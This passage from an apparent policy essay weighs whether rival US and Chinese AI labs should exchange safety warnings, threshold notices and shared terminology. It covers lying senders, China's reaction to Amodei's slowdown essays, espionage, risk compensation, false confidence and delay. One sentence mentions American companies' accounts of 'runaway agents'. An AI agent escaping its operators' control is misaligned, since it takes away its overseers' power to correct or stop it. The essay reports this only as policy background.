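The sender also has less reason to lie if a warning prompts a search rather than a pause. A false warning that prompts a search wastes a day of the rival's work, while one that prompts a pause could gain the sender weeks. Frequent false warnings could still waste time, and the receiver would find it hard to tell whether the sender was lying or its warnings just didn't apply to the receiver's systems. If half of an honest sender's warnings apply, the chance of five empty searches in a row is about 3%. After five, the receiver would be right to suspect the sender of lying, but it couldn't be sure.

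Threshold notices are much more vulnerable to this problem, since the receiver has no records of its own to search. Terminology is hardly vulnerable, because an agreed definition is not a report of what has happened.

### How China received Amodei's appeal

The reaction to Amodei's first essay was close to the case in the bottom row of the table. He called for slower AI development. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and asked the US government to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China.

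China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). The commerce ministry saw the essay as further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry treated a personal blog post almost as White House policy.

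Chinese commentators looked mostly at what the senders stood to gain. Global Times (2026) listed Anthropic's defence contract, worth up to $200 million, and its $40 million donation to a group that favours tighter chip controls. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei wanted to use safety to protect the commercial advantage of closed models. Readers should treat cheap talk this way, by asking what the sender would say if the claim were false.

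Some of the commentary went beyond healthy suspicion. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts interpret Amodei's appeal to slow down and American politicians' refusal to do so as two versions of the same plan to contain China. Readers who draw the same conclusion from opposite statements learn nothing from either, and they might dismiss an honest warning from a San Francisco lab in the same way.

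Critics outside China were dismissive too. Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy", and Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. China Daily, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, suspected a scheme to "blunt China's AI advance" but still urged China and the United States to cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Chinese officials had also accepted American companies' accounts of their runaway agents as evidence of a real danger, so these accounts were better received than the advice to slow down.

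A sender can make advice more believable by making a sacrifice that a liar would not make. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". But outsiders can't see when a lab starts pretraining, and a leading lab can wait more easily than one that is behind. His second essay also repeated the demand to block chips, so suspicious readers in Beijing had little reason to change their minds.

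None of this shows how engineers in Hangzhou would react to a private warning with no request attached. Finding out would require sending a few and seeing whether the recipients search.

### Learning too much from each other

Regular contact lets each side learn things that the other didn't mean to reveal. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, presents this as a reason to talk. Quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she said that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and where it has succeeded and failed. Without them, she said, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them.

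This is a good argument for Washington, which can learn from even a fruitless meeting. But Chinese officials can read the argument too, and the insight Chu values weakens China's security. The more openly Americans describe talks as a source of intelligence, the less a Chinese lab should want to contribute.

Personal relationships add another danger. An engineer who has read about executives suspected of having affairs with foreign intelligence assets will hesitate to befriend someone at a lab in Hangzhou.

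Rival labs can exchange warnings without being on friendly terms. A lab can send them as plain text from a shared mailbox, without links or attachments that might carry malicious code, and keep copies for its security staff. This leaves little room for recruitment or casual questions. A hostile sender could still invent a fault and watch whether the rival takes a service offline, so the receiver should avoid reacting visibly where it can.

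Of the three messages, terminology reveals the least in writing, but it may be the most exposed to ordinary espionage because experts usually have to meet to agree on definitions. Only the security services know how often such meetings lead to recruitment attempts, and they are unlikely to publish the figures.

### Seatbelts and faster driving

RAND fears that sharing the "seatbelts and brakes" of AI could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If their systems became more reliable, people would trust them with more important work, including military work. China might become a stronger competitor, or put slightly safer but still unreliable systems in positions where a failure could start a crisis. Accidents could also cause harm outside China.

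Suppose an agent fails disastrously once in 10,000 missions, and an army uses it for 1,000 missions a year. The army should expect 0.1 disasters a year. If a repair halves the failure rate and this encourages the army to triple its missions, the expected number rises to 0.15. The repair lowers the expected number of disasters only if use less than doubles.

A warning should be less likely than a new safety technique to make companies take more risks, because it tells them that their systems are more dangerous than they had assumed. A threshold notice is more worrying because it shows what AI can do, which may encourage an army to seek the same capability.

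Armies won't publish the figures needed to settle this. Companies could provide a first estimate by reporting how much their use of agents rose after a known repair, and whether failures fell by a larger factor.

### False confidence and lost laws

Silence can mislead people who trust a channel. Suppose the Hangzhou lab has a 20% chance of a serious incident in a given year, and a 30% chance of reporting one if it happens. After a year without a report, the San Francisco lab should still put the chance that an incident occurred at about 15%. Managers who assume that every incident gets reported would put it at zero and might relax their own precautions.

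Formal promises can have the same effect. In 2015, the American and Chinese governments promised not to support cyber-theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel writes that the agreement was short-lived and unenforceable, and that neither side trusted the other to judge what counted as intent. A company that relaxed its defences because of that promise would have made a mistake.

Politicians could also use an exchange as a reason to do nothing more. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves, and he could cite warnings between American and Chinese labs as evidence. Greg Casar, a congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, answered Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)).

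Voluntary steps don't have to displace laws. In the essay that Casar was answering, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary measures and asked Congress for mandatory testing. InfoCom reports that he argued a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Labs could also announce that their exchange replaces neither testing nor law, though this statement too would have little credibility unless they supported the laws. There is little direct evidence that voluntary steps displace laws. The clearest sign would be opponents of a bill citing the exchange as a reason to vote against it.

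### Talking in order to delay

According to Kimmel, some people in Washington think China gains from drawn-out negotiations because delay preserves the status quo. He adds that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting. They might want to have something to announce after a difficult summit, to look responsible, or to delay binding rules.

He considers these fair points but not reasons to give up, and he would leave disputes such as chip controls to the economic talks. He also asked 13 people from his professional network and referrals, seven of them former American officials, to rate 12 possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials rated only nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software above 50% for feasibility. The sample is tiny, but specialists in AI safety and unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic than the former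 officials, who had experience of official negotiations.

In November, the Commerce Department's new chip limits came three days before Trump and Xi met, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This single episode is weak evidence that talks are not an effective way to stall, since one would expect Washington to hold back new restrictions during talks if they were.

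McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship can produce, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Yet he told the same panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, VOA reports. The leaders announced no major breakthrough at the Shenzhen summit, which is consistent with his doubts. Chan likewise told AFP that a "grand bargain" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

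A low limit counts most against exchanges that require negotiation, because two labs could argue for years about definitions or about when a threshold notice is due. A voluntary warning requires no agreement, so it avoids that delay.

### Which messages are most exposed?

The ratings below are judgements about how much force each objection has against each message.

| Objection | Warning | Threshold notice | Terminology | Can better design answer it? |
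|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race knowingly | Weak, unless the repair is expensive | Strong | Strong if no messages follow | Partly, by asking for a search and not a pause |
| The news comes out anyway | Weak before publication, strong after | Strong near release | Weak | Partly, by sending early |
| Labs hide their worst cases | Strong | Moderate | None | Barely |
| Governments can do it better | Strong for spillovers, weak for shared faults | Moderate | Moderate | Yes, by using both routes |
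| Senders exaggerate | Weak | Strong | None | Yes for warnings, barely for notices |
| Contact helps spies | Weak in writing | Moderate | Strong if experts meet | Mostly |
| Safer systems invite riskier use | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Partly, by leaving out the repair |
| Silence or promises create false confidence | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Partly, by telling readers that reports are incomplete |
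| The exchange displaces laws | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Barely |
| Talks delay action | Weak | Strong | Strong | Yes, with deadlines |

Hidden cases and false confidence are worse together. A lab could send nine honest warnings, earn a reputation for candour, and then say nothing about a tenth fault. The better the lab's record, the more readily its rival would take silence to mean that there was no fault to report.
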